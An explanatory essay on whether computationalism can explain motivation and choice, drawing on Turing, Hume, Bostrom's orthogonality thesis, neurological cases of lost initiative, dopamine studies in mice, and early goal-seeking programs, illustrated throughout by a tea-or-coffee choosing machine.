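# Whether treating persons as computing systems can explain motivation and choice

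## What does it mean to say that a person is a program with more power and different code?

In the philosophy of mind, computationalism is the hypothesis that cognition is the computation of functions, where a function is a rule that pairs each input with an output. That wording comes from Dietrich's *Computationalism* (1990), which applies the hypothesis to everything from recognising food to proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Some people who accept it conclude that a human being is the same sort of thing as a piece of running software, and differs only in having more computing power and different code. Motivation and choice make that conclusion harder to defend. People do one thing rather than another because of what they want, while someone who knows a computer's program can often explain why the computer does one thing rather than another. Philosophers disagree about whether these two explanations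 are of the same kind.

### Programs, states and universal machines

In 1950 the word "computer" could still mean a person who did calculations by hand. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, used that person to explain how the machines work. The human computer follows a book of rules, with no authority to depart from them, and uses as much paper as the job needs. In the machine, a store replaces the paper, an executive unit performs single operations such as adding two numbers, and a control ensures that the instructions are carried out in the right order. The book of rules becomes a table of instructions in the store, and that table is the program. Some instructions are conditional. In one of Turing's examples, the control takes its next instruction from position 6707 if position 4505 holds a zero, and otherwise continues in sequence. The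 same program can therefore do different things depending on what the store contains.

A machine's state is the internal condition that, together with the input, determines what the machine does next. Turing's simple example is a wheel with three positions that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one of those positions. The wheel's position is the machine's state, and anyone who knows it and what the lever is doing can predict the next position.

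The standard abstract model, the Turing machine, adds a tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes its core as a transition function, δ(state, symbol) = (new symbol, direction, next state). Given the current state and the symbol on the square of tape in front of the machine, the function determines what the machine writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters. Two states are enough to print 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. To explain why it just wrote a 1, we only need to say that it was in state 2.

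Turing showed in 1936 that one computing machine can do the work of all the others. To make machine U do the work of machine T, we write a coded description of T on U's tape. One stretch of U's tape holds T's rules, and another holds a running record of T's tape contents, reading position and state. At each step, U finds the rule that matches T's current state and symbol, then writes out T's next configuration. A machine that can do this for every T is universal, and ordinary digital computers are universal apart from the limits of their memory. Turing wrote in 1950 that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody has to design a new machine for each new job.

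Speed and memory matter a great deal in practice. The abstract machine has an endless tape and as long as it likes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some functions it can compute would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. A small, slow machine may never finish. But power bears only on whether the machine gets through a computation, and how soon. Which computation it is getting through depends on the program. (There are also problems that no program solves at any size, such as telling of every Turing machine whether it will ever print a given symbol. Extra power is no help with those.)

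### The power claim and the power-and-coding claim

People who call a person a big program may be making either of two claims. The power claim is that a person differs from a program only in power, meaning how fast the system computes and how much it can store. The power-and-coding claim is that the two differ only in power and coding, where coding is everything that determines what a system computes, whether programmed, learned or inherited. Both claims compare a person with a running program, since a program sitting on a disk does nothing.

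Universality makes the power claim look doubtful. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter from an older edition of their artificial intelligence textbook, Russell and Norvig note that a machine with k bits of storage can hold any one of exactly 2^k different programs, so ten bits allow 1,024. Two machines with the same speed and memory can therefore do entirely different things. One might play chess while the other prints invoices, and a description of their power would not show which was which.

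The computer scientist Thomas Dean defends the claim that a person is a program with more power and different code. In *Ain't Nobody Here But Us Machines*, he calls himself a biological robot controlled by a biological computer, and argues that the most interesting computational difference between his laptop and his brain is their software. He says his genes supplied the firmware, his parents and teachers supplied some useful programs, and he writes others for himself. He grants that his brain computes many things in parallel, but a single processor can compute anything a parallel machine can, given enough time.

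The mathematics does not prove him right. Turing's theorem is about machines that move in discrete steps, and Turing said that the nervous system is not one of them. He replied that a digital computer could still answer well enough that a questioner could not tell the difference, which is a claim about behaviour. Dean likewise admits that getting from "we're molecular machines" to the idea that ordinary computing hardware could realise us takes "another leap of faith".

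The opposite worry is that such a broad definition of coding makes the claim trivially true, since on a generous reading anything that changes state is a computer. Dietrich gives the example of an object lowered into water, which someone might describe as computing Archimedes's principle. He admits that he has no agreed way to rule such cases out. Instead, he asks that a computational explanation break the system's overall function into smaller functions and show how these interact to produce the behaviour. Under that requirement, the power-and-coding claim is not trivial. It implies that a person's wanting and choosing come from procedures that could in principle be written down, and that flesh, upbringing and evolutionary history matter only through the procedures they produce.

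### Turing on storage and programming

Turing expected computers to become powerful enough to play the imitation game well, and thought the coding would be the hard part. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The computer then running at Manchester could store about 165,000 binary digits, and estimates for the brain ran from 10^10 to 10^15. Turing favored the low end and supposed that the brain used most of its capacity to retain visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game required more than 10^9 binary digits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He was even less worried about speed, because the machine parts he compared to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster.

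The remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily at that rate for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, and his plan included learned code from the start. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, partly by reward and punishment.

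Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling a computer from a person after five minutes of questioning. Russell and Norvig recorded after the deadline that no program had come close against trained judges, though home computers by then had disks that held far more than Turing's estimate of 10^9 binary digits. The missed date is consistent both with Turing's view that programming was the bottleneck and with his having underestimated the storage needed. His forecast was about conversation, not motivation. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and his paper contains no theory of what it is for a machine or a person to want something.

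### Reducing motives, eliminating them, and describing them at another level

A defender of the power-and-coding claim will probably say that wanting is "nothing but" computation, which could mean either that wanting reduces to computation or that wanting does not exist. To reduce one thing to another, in the usual philosophical sense, is to hold that it is real and that it is nothing over and above the other thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* uses headaches as an example. A scientist who finds the full physical and chemical conditions for a headache has explained the headache, but the patient still has it. To eliminate something is to conclude that it does not exist. Physicians stopped believing in demons when they came to explain certain afflictions as mental illness, and chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly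 gave off.

Which of these would happen to desires is a central question in the philosophy of mind, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* (2003) defines eliminative materialism as the radical claim that some or all of the mental states people ordinarily believe in do not exist. Paul Churchland argues in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* that everyday explanations in terms of desires and beliefs rest on rough laws, much as a scientific theory does. This opens the way to eliminative materialism, because a theory can be false.

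People can easily slide from reduction to elimination without noticing. Schwartz, in *Reduction, Elimination, and the Mental*, thinks many philosophers oppose reduction because of a misunderstanding that makes them fear it would abolish the mind. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, makes a similar point with a poem by Keats, who complained that philosophy would empty the haunted air and the gnomed mine and unweave the rainbow. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, the ghosts and gnomes are gone, but the rainbow is still there.

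A more modest option is to say that talk of motives and talk of machine states describe one system at two levels. In *Downward Causation*, the physicist Sean Carroll gives the example of a box of gas, which one can describe as a crowd of molecules or as a fluid, with a map from one description to the other. The finer description does not automatically explain more. According to Robertson and Wilson, in *Levels of Explanation*, it has gradually become orthodoxy that the best explanation of something need not lie at the most fundamental level. Someone who takes this view of motives can say "she wanted a drink" and "her brain went through these states" and mean both, but the answer is weak because it does not yet explain how the two are related.

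The same thinker can combine these attitudes. Dietrich keeps the idea that thoughts are about things and extends it to computers, but he gives up decisions. He argues that if computationalism is right, neither humans nor computers make decisions, at least if a decision is a willful selection among alternatives. So it is useful to ask whether a computational account of a particular motive or choice is meant to explain it or to deny that it exists.

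### The causal, reason and ownership questions

The same puzzle came up in November 2015 on The Philosophy Forum, an online discussion board, where a member had been reading an essay on the ethical importance of video-game characters. In *At what point does something become a Preference Rather than a Program?*, _db (2015) started with the letter A on a word processor's screen. The software keeps the letter there, but deleting it surely doesn't go against any preference of the letter's. _db then considered a game character that attacks the player and defends itself, and proposed that the line between program and preference falls at sentience, where a being "takes ownership of its programming".

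One member, Moliere, replied that the difference between a person and a program is one of kind and that preferences are not built out of programs at all. Another, Soylent, objected that the likeness between people and computers is only an analogy, and that an analogy cannot settle the difference in dispute. A third, Cavacava, argued that a program can copy a person's preference for tea over coffee and coffee over milk, but its filters never change, whereas the person can have milk today "because I feel like it".

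The remark is wrong about machines. Turing's conditional instructions already let a fixed program give different results on different days, and his learning machines change some of their own rules. But this correction misses some truth in the remark, because a person who says "Because I feel like it" is not describing filters.

Suppose a woman at breakfast takes tea over coffee. A program beside her controls a mechanical arm. It stores a number for each drink, compares the numbers, and moves the arm to the drink with the higher number, which is also the tea.

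The causal question is what made the system do one thing rather than another. For the program, the answer is the higher stored number and the instruction that compares the two numbers. Finding this answer takes some care, because different procedures can produce identical behaviour. Dietrich describes two devices that both give 28 for four times seven, one by adding up four sevens and the other by looking up the product in a table. Similarly, the arm might run on a list with "tea" entered for every morning of the year, without comparing anything. For the woman, the causal answer will include her brain, and perhaps her habits and beliefs.

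The reason question asks what made the action worth doing from the agent's point of view. Its answer can differ from the causal explanation, even when all the causes are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but what moves him, as he sees it, is her supposed infidelity, because he is thinking about Desdemona and not about his own beliefs. Nothing actually counts in favour of killing her, since she is innocent. Similarly, the woman at breakfast thinks the coffee is stale when it is fresh. Her belief helps to explain why she takes tea, and she would give the staleness as her reason, but she had no such reason to avoid the coffee. In the program's case, the hotel may have given tea the higher number because it had ordered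 too much of it, which would be a good reason, but the hotel's and not the program's.

The ownership question is what makes an action the agent's own doing rather than an event inside the agent. If a spasm throws the woman's hand against the teacup, the movement has a cause in her nervous system, but she has not taken tea. Likewise, if a technician steers the mechanical arm by remote control, the program has not selected anything. _db's phrase about ownership concerns this question, as does the old complaint that a machine only does what someone tells it to do. Dean accepts an action as his own when his thoughts, feelings and past determine it. This leaves open whether the arm's movement would count as the program's own whenever the program's stored numbers produce it, and whether Dean would object if it did.

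An account may answer one of these questions and fail another. A complete printout of the tea program answers the causal question, but a person could know it by heart and still be unable to say what, if anything, made tea worth taking. "Coffee keeps her awake" makes sense of what the woman does in the morning without describing the mechanism. Suppose a man who is trying to give up coffee reaches for a cup anyway. A physiologist can trace the craving, and the man can say that he saw relief in the coffee. He may still insist that the craving, rather than he, reached for the cup, and we can't tell from either the physiology or his reason whether to believe him.

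## Can more computing power give a system motives?

If the power claim is true, a program without motives would acquire them once it ran on a fast enough machine with enough memory. There is a short argument against this:

1. If power alone gave a system its motives, any two systems with the same power would have the same motives.
2. Two systems with the same power can rank the same options in opposite orders.
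3. Systems that rank the same options in opposite orders do not have the same motives.

Computing power alone therefore does not give a system its motives. The mechanical arm from the breakfast table, which stores 3 for tea and 2 for coffee, illustrates the second premise. It takes tea because its instructions send it to the higher number. A copy with identical hardware and the same stored numbers, but an instruction to choose the lower one, would take coffee. If both machines ran a million times faster, they would reach their choices sooner but would not change them. Extra memory would let them store a longer menu, but it would not supply the numbers for the new drinks.

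Even if a mechanical arm has no motives, the claim that more computing power gives a system motives still fails, because a millionfold speed-up has not given the arm any.

Extra computing power can still change what a machine does. Suppose coffee is worth 2 points at breakfast and another 4 at eleven o'clock, when it keeps the drinker awake through a meeting, while tea is worth 3 points at breakfast and nothing later. A slow machine that picks the higher total has to choose before it has worked out the eleven o'clock figure, so it compares 3 with 2 and takes tea. A faster one has time to include that figure, so it compares 3 with 6 and takes coffee. With the same extra speed, the machine that picks the lower total switches from coffee to tea, so the two still disagree. Philosophers distinguish instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else, from final goals, which it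 pursues for their own sake. The extra speed changed which drink served each machine's rule, but it didn't change the rule.

(Comparisons between small and large language models, the neural networks that people train to continue text, do not isolate power in this way. A larger network has usually learned different things as well, so if preferences grow more coherent with size, the reason may lie in the coding.)

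### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

In the eighteenth century, David Hume drew a similar line between reasoning and goals in people. He held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If the woman at breakfast learns that coffee would keep her awake through a meeting, she will drink it for that reason only if she wants to stay awake. She can use reasoning to find the means to her goals, or to correct a mistaken belief that the coffee is stale, but on Hume's view reasoning cannot supply the goals. He accepted the extreme consequence that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger.

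In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. On this view, a very intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of calculating digits of pi forever.

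Bostrom admits some exceptions. Complex motivations take up memory, so a very simple system may be unable to hold them. A system may not count as having a goal unless the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, and that connection may require processing power and perhaps intelligence. Finally, an intelligent machine that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In the first two cases, a system can have too little computing power for a certain motive, but adding power would only make the motive possible.

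The thesis would follow from Hume's view, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. He also allows for minds so alien that nothing in them corresponds to a belief or a desire.

His claim is much stronger than the equal-power argument, which needs only one pair of equally powerful machines that differ in their motives. His claim is also about intelligence, which requires suitable coding as well as computing power. If even intelligence leaves final goals open, power can hardly determine them. But the thesis is about what is possible, and people might still be built so that ability and motivation always occur together. The effects of brain damage offer a partial test of whether they do.

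### Patients who can reason and start almost nothing

In the 1980s the neurologist Laplane and his colleagues in Paris described two patients who did almost nothing unless someone prompted them. One had fallen ill after a wasp sting and the other after carbon monoxide poisoning. Neurologists now call the condition auto-activation deficit. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* defines it as an inability to start one's own thoughts or actions, while the ability to act in response to outside prompts is relatively spared. The damage is usually on both sides of the brain, in the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that help start and organise actions.

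Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes two of his own patients. One, a retired police officer of 64, stopped making plans and never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any. He seemed as satisfied eating dishes he used to dislike as eating his old favourites. The other, a university professor of 60, used to start work at three in the morning. In more than seven years of appointments after his illness, he never began a conversation with his neurologist. He sat in silence until the first question, answered it briefly and well, and said when asked that he had been thinking of nothing. Neither man seemed sad or anxious.

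The professor's memory was intact and his general intellectual level was high, but he did very badly on a test in which the patient must use trial and error to discover the rule for sorting a pack of cards. After fifty attempts he had not found the first rule. The police officer also had moderate trouble with such tests. So their reasoning was somewhat affected, though these tests may partly measure initiative, since they require the patient to keep producing new guesses. Habib adds that even prompting sometimes fails.

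Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, compared thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit with thirteen unmedicated patients who had Parkinson's disease, which also often brings apathy. In one task, the experimenters told people how hard to squeeze a hand grip. In the other, people could win different sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed, and electrodes recorded the changes in the skin that accompany emotional arousal. The two groups responded similarly to the instructions and had similar skin responses to the money. But the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for larger sums, and the patients with auto-activation deficit did not. It seems that the patients with auto-activation deficit still registered what the money was worth, but that this no longer affected how hard they squeezed.

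In a person, a ranking of options can apparently survive after it stops guiding movement, which complicates the idea that a motive is a place in a ranking. The mechanical arm has no such gap between ranking and doing, since its program uses the numbers only to steer. Bostrom's requirement that a goal be connected to an agent's decisions therefore matters in practice, because a stored number that no instruction uses has no effect on what the system does.

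The motivation can also come back. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a 41-year-old man, KD, who had two small strokes in the basal ganglia. His IQ was in the normal range, but he had lost his job and lacked the motivation to claim unemployment benefit. After moving flats he left his music system unconnected, though he had been an enthusiast. In one test he had to look as quickly as possible at a target on the left or right, and only one side offered money. Healthy volunteers took an average of 206 milliseconds to start moving their eyes to the paying side and 219 to the other. KD took 235 and 236 milliseconds, so the money made almost no difference to his speed.

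An hour after a dose of L-DOPA, a drug that the brain converts into the chemical messenger dopamine, KD's times were 211 and 238. Healthy people showed no comparable change on the same dose. The difference between the two sides disappeared when he stopped medication for four weeks, so practice is unlikely to explain it. The difference returned when he took another drug, which acts on dopamine receptors, and he also talked more freely and found a job. A single patient cannot establish much about everyone else. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes another patient with the condition, followed for three years, whom L-DOPA did not help.

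That patient, LD, was a 26-year-old kitchen aide who came out of a coma after a heroin overdose with auto-activation deficit and poor memory and planning. Between months 15 and 36, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent, and he began choosing films and going shopping again, but his memory and planning changed little. Habib reports the opposite course in a travelling salesman with damage to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. His memory and abstract reasoning recovered within a year, but his inertia remained. Ability and motivation can evidently recover separately, although LD's injury was widespread and Riveros and colleagues know of very few comparable cases.

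These cases don't isolate the effect of computing power. A stroke destroys tissue, but it also breaks connections, which changes what the brain computes and so counts as a change in coding. Still, the cases are evidence against the idea that anyone who can remember, calculate and reason will therefore be motivated to act.

### EVR's choices and the mice that stopped eating

People also often cite a patient known as EVR. According to *Opening the "Black Box"*, he had a tumour in the lower part of his frontal lobes at 35, and surgeons removed it. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* summarises the case: EVR had been a successful accountant, and after the damage his intellect and memory were still above average. Yet he went through two divorces in two years, drifted from job to job and went bankrupt in a venture with a disreputable partner. Choosing a restaurant could take him two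 hours or more. The original report by Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio, quoted in *Economic and social values in the brain*, mentions that he would discuss each restaurant's seating plan.

EVR was active enough, so his case is less informative about motivation than the professor's. His difficulty was in choosing. In 1994 Bechara and colleagues gave patients with similar damage a gambling task, and the patients kept choosing badly even after repeated losses. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes three explanations that the experimenters considered. The patients might be especially drawn to rewards, indifferent to punishments, or insensitive to later consequences of either kind. To test these, the experimenters reversed the order, making the punishment immediate and the reward delayed. Healthy people learned to prefer the better decks, but the patients again favoured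 the worse ones, as one would expect if future consequences had little influence on their choices.

Their preferences may be more orderly than this suggests. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) had people with damage in this region choose repeatedly between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles. Earlier researchers had suspected that such patients preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. With a better statistical test, Yu and colleagues found that the patients' choices varied more than other people's from one occasion to the next but fitted a consistent order. A noisy ranking could perhaps explain some of the hours EVR spent choosing restaurants, though nobody tested him for it.

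EVR's case is also questionable evidence for the orthogonality thesis. He scored well on intelligence tests, but Bostrom defines intelligence as skill in prediction and planning, and EVR's bankruptcy suggests he may have lacked that skill. His case does show that a person can do well on intelligence tests and still make poor choices.

Experimenters can remove dopamine from mice and then restore it. Zhou and Palmiter bred mice that could not make dopamine because they lacked the enzyme that produces its precursor, L-DOPA. *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* reports that the mice became inactive and stopped feeding a few weeks after birth. Without treatment they starve, even with food beside them. The nerve cells that normally release dopamine, and their connections, looked normal. Within minutes of an L-DOPA injection, the mice moved and ate more than ordinary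 mice. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, restoring dopamine to a tenth of its normal level in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia where it mainly acts, was enough for normal feeding.

Dopamine also works as a learning signal, so perhaps the mice had never learned what food was good for, but one experiment makes that less likely. Robinson and colleagues gave dopamine-deficient mice caffeine, which made them active by another route, and let them explore a T-shaped maze with food in it. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005) reports that when the mice received L-DOPA on a later day, their behaviour showed that they had already learned where the food was. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* reports that after gene therapy restored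 dopamine signalling to part of the striatum, such mice were willing to press a lever for food as often as normal mice, even when each reward required many presses. The experimenters concluded that the untreated mice had lacked motivation.

But a mouse that wants food will also starve if it can barely move. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, the experimenters watched similar mice 72 hours after their last dose of L-DOPA. The mice went to their food about as often as ordinary mice, and they ate a soft gel because they had difficulty with hard pellets. Their total intake fell, but the experimenters inferred that they were still motivated to eat. The mice are therefore weaker evidence than the human patients, who had no limb weakness and could say what, if anything, they were thinking.

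### Could enough reasoning show what is worth wanting?

Rationalists about motivation reject Hume's division between reason and desire. They think that someone who reasons well enough will see that certain things are worth wanting, and that seeing this can motivate a person without a prior desire. If they are right, sufficiently good reasoners would tend to agree about ends, and the two breakfast machines have different ends only because neither reasons about what it is doing.

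Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. A follower of Hume will ask what the man has got wrong, since he knows how much the agony will hurt and may plan for it with great skill.

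Bostrom says the man need not be unintelligent, because his reasoning about means may be perfect, but takes no side on whether he is irrational. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a highly intelligent machine might lack the faculty needed to understand them. A rationalist can fairly object that Bostrom wins the point by definition, because he leaves insight into ends out of "intelligence". Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly because he wants to predict what powerful systems will do, and a system with excellent planning would still do a great deal if its ends were dreadful.

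The professor's case gives the rationalists a little support. "I do things just because I ought to," he told his doctors, without any liking or enthusiasm, and he said that he ate only on principle. Perhaps the judgement that he ought to get up was enough to get him up, though such judgements moved him to do very little. Hume's followers could answer that he still had some desire to do his duty, or that forty years of getting up had left a habit.

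Even if the rationalists are right, more computing power alone would not give a system motives. A faster processor makes an invoice-printing machine print faster, but it does not make the machine reflect on what is worth wanting. To reach the insight that rationalists describe, a system must have procedures for weighing reasons and changing its goals in response, and those procedures are part of its coding. Rationalism could at most show that every system with the right coding and enough power ends up with similar motives.

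Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give another reason to question the separation. They describe agency as seven capacities: to represent the world, have goals, assign expected values to possible actions, decide, plan, learn from outcomes, and do these things more or less independently. Even a sponge larva has some of these capacities, since it swims towards light and finds a place to settle. Agents learn by acting because the result of each action can contradict what they expected. Animals that could pursue food and safety could therefore discover how their surroundings worked, which made them better at pursuing both. On this account, intelligence could not have emerged without agency developing alongside it.

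Chai and Railton's example from AI is AlphaZero, a system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input, and it came up with entirely new moves. But its goal throughout was to win, and practice gave it no reason to prefer a draw. Chai and Railton themselves note that people mostly set the goals of present AI systems, whereas animals form and revise their own.

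Their argument does not refute the equal-power argument, but it does challenge the idea of building a vast intellect first and adding motives later. MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009) suggests that a superintelligent machine might turn out like Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who has an enormous mind but no large goal and spends most of his time complaining. If intelligence has to grow through the pursuit of goals, it is hard to see how such a machine could have learned so much without ever wanting anything. It could still have lost its goals afterwards. Similarly, the professor fell ill after decades of work, gardening and fine cooking, and he kept most of what he had learned after he stopped wanting to use it.

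## What in a program makes it take one action rather than another?

The explanation for what a system does has to come from its code, because computing power does not determine which action it takes. Programmers have written code that selects actions in several different ways, from a one-line rule to a plan that takes weeks to carry out. To explain why the mechanical arm took tea, it helps to know what selected that action and what change would have led to a different one. Saying only that "the program" made the arm do it leaves out both.

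### Rules and feedback

A fixed rule pairs a condition with a response. A motion-sensitive light switch turns on a lamp when something moves in front of it, and the arm that has "tea" entered for every morning of the year works the same way. The date selects the tea, so the arm would make coffee only if someone edited the list. It would make the same pouring motion even if the teapot were empty. Chai and Railton see little agency in light switches or in individual nerve cells, which can only start one of a fixed set of responses.

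A thermostat compares a temperature reading with a setting and turns the heating on when the reading is below the setting. The difference between the two numbers determines the action. We can change what the thermostat does by turning the dial or warming the room. We can also hold a match under the sensor, which turns the heating off even if the house is cold. The thermostat acts on the reading whether or not it is accurate, much as Othello acted on his false belief about Desdemona.

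In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow argued that some machines have purposes. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A clock is not purposeful in this sense, because its hands do not move toward any final position, even though its maker had a purpose. Nor is a gun, since anyone can fire it at random. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful. It works by negative feedback, in which signals from the target show how far off course the torpedo is, and the steering acts to reduce that error. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy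 plane would be by the time a shell could reach it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought human movement worked similarly. When we lift a glass of water to drink, we choose the result, and the sequence of muscle contractions follows automatically. If a machine overcorrects its errors, it swings further to each side until it misses the target. When people with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, lift a glass of water, the hand shakes more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. This resemblance led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement.

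This account also answers an old objection to explanations by purpose, which was that they seemed to make a later event, such as hitting the ship, the cause of an earlier one, such as turning left. The torpedo turns because of its present error, so the cause doesn't come after the effect.

But feedback needs a source of signals. A snake sees the frog before it strikes, but the strike is too fast for any further signal from the frog to correct it. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be and gets no signal from there, so it must have some way of extrapolating. A man who searches a cupboard for coffee when the house has run out is harder still to explain, because there is no coffee to give a signal. We could say that the error is the difference between what he sees in the cupboard and a description of coffee stored in his head, which seems right. But his search then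 makes sense only if we look inside him, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had set out to classify behaviour by its inputs and outputs alone.

### Searching for a way to a goal

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, which stored a description of its goal. It compared the goal with the present situation, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If something prevented the operation, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis, and illustrated it with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the people there that he needs one, so he telephones them.

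We could not understand the father's telephone call without knowing the chain of goals behind it. We can also infer from the chain that he would not have called if he had wanted to keep his son at home, owned a second car, or thought of walking.

Simon's *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) gives a smaller example, a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street. The top-level program calls a subprogram for walking one block, then another for crossing an intersection, and repeats both until the walker reaches the right block. The subprogram for walking a block consists of a step with the left foot, a step with the right foot, and a check for the end of the block. If we ask why the left foot just moved, there is a correct answer at each level.

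Such a program also needs a rule for when to stop looking. Simon lists four reasons a search may end: it has reached the goal, found something good enough (he called this satisficing), run out of time, or tried every method on a list without success. Changing only this rule can change the outcome. Suppose the arm still stores 3 for tea and 2 for coffee, but accepts the first drink that scores at least 2. If it looks at the coffee first, it takes coffee even though tea scores higher, so moving the pots could change its choice.

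Altmann and Trafton (2002) point out that people very often have to set a goal aside and return to it later, perhaps because they must achieve a subgoal first or because something in the world is in the way. A program can do this by storing the unfinished goal and a record of how far it had got. In the programs of that period, though, most other goals were steps towards one main goal, which drew a well-known objection.

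### Neisser's objections and Simon's reply

The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1963 that people who expected machines to think as humans do had misunderstood human thought. He named three features of human thinking that no existing or planned program had. It is part of a continuing process of growth. It begins closely tied to emotions and never entirely separates from them. Finally, nearly everything people do, including thinking, serves several motives at once.

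Simon agreed that this was a fair description of the programs, but he replied that programs could have motives and emotional interruptions without any fundamental change in how they worked.

Simon had two ways of handling several motives. In the first, goals wait in a queue. If hunger arises while the system is busy, the goal of finding food waits until the current task ends. This works if the needs together take up only a small part of the available time and each goal joins the queue well before survival depends on it. Hunger therefore has to start early enough, given how much food the body can store and how long food usually takes to find. The second way puts several requirements into a single goal. A hungry gentleman, for example, dresses for dinner and eats legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork. Simon saw no need to call any one of these requirements "the goal", at least for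 explaining when the man stops. Chess programs of the time already chose moves by weighing the safety of their pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move.

A program that works through its goals in a queue could respond too late to an emergency such as a kitchen fire. Simon therefore added an interrupt, a process that keeps checking for urgent conditions while the main program runs and can suspend it when it finds one. Bodily needs such as hunger and thirst grow with the time since the last meal or drink, and each becomes urgent enough to interrupt when it reaches a threshold. Two people with the same goals and information may therefore stop work to eat at different times, one at noon and the other at three, because their thresholds differ.

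Simon connected the interrupt with emotion. A sudden loud noise interrupts what a person is doing, arouses the body and produces a feeling. Learning usually makes such interruptions rarer. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while an experienced cyclist has combined the two tasks and talks calmly. Simon thought other people cause so much emotion because they are the most active and unpredictable part of anyone's surroundings.

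Simon's answer about multiple motives succeeds, since a program can have more than one. Beaudoin and Sloman later built on it in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (1991), which starts from the premise that human beings have many independent sources of motivation, so no single top-level goal can explain what they do. Simon's answer about emotion is less complete. He dealt with the interruption but largely ignored the bodily arousal and the feeling, and he doubted that his theory covered the intense emotion of someone listening to music. A program with an interrupt would stop working on its crossword when the smoke alarm went off, but we still wouldn't know whether it was frightened. Simon left growth to another paper.

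### Expected value and a changing appetite

So far the arm has compared drinks as if it knew what it would get. Suppose that fresh coffee is worth 8 to it and stale coffee nothing, while hot tea is worth 5 and cold tea nothing. The arm puts the chance that the tea is hot at 0.9, and the chance that the coffee is fresh at 0.5. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together:

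- tea: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5
- coffee: 0.5 × 8 = 4

An arm that takes the drink with the higher expected value takes tea, although it assigns a higher value to fresh coffee than to hot tea. If it then detects a smell of roasting and raises the chance of fresh coffee to 0.7, the expected value of coffee becomes 5.6 and the arm takes coffee, even though the values assigned to the drinks have not changed. The arm switches once the chance of fresh coffee passes 0.5625, which is the expected value of tea (4.5) divided by the value of fresh coffee (8).

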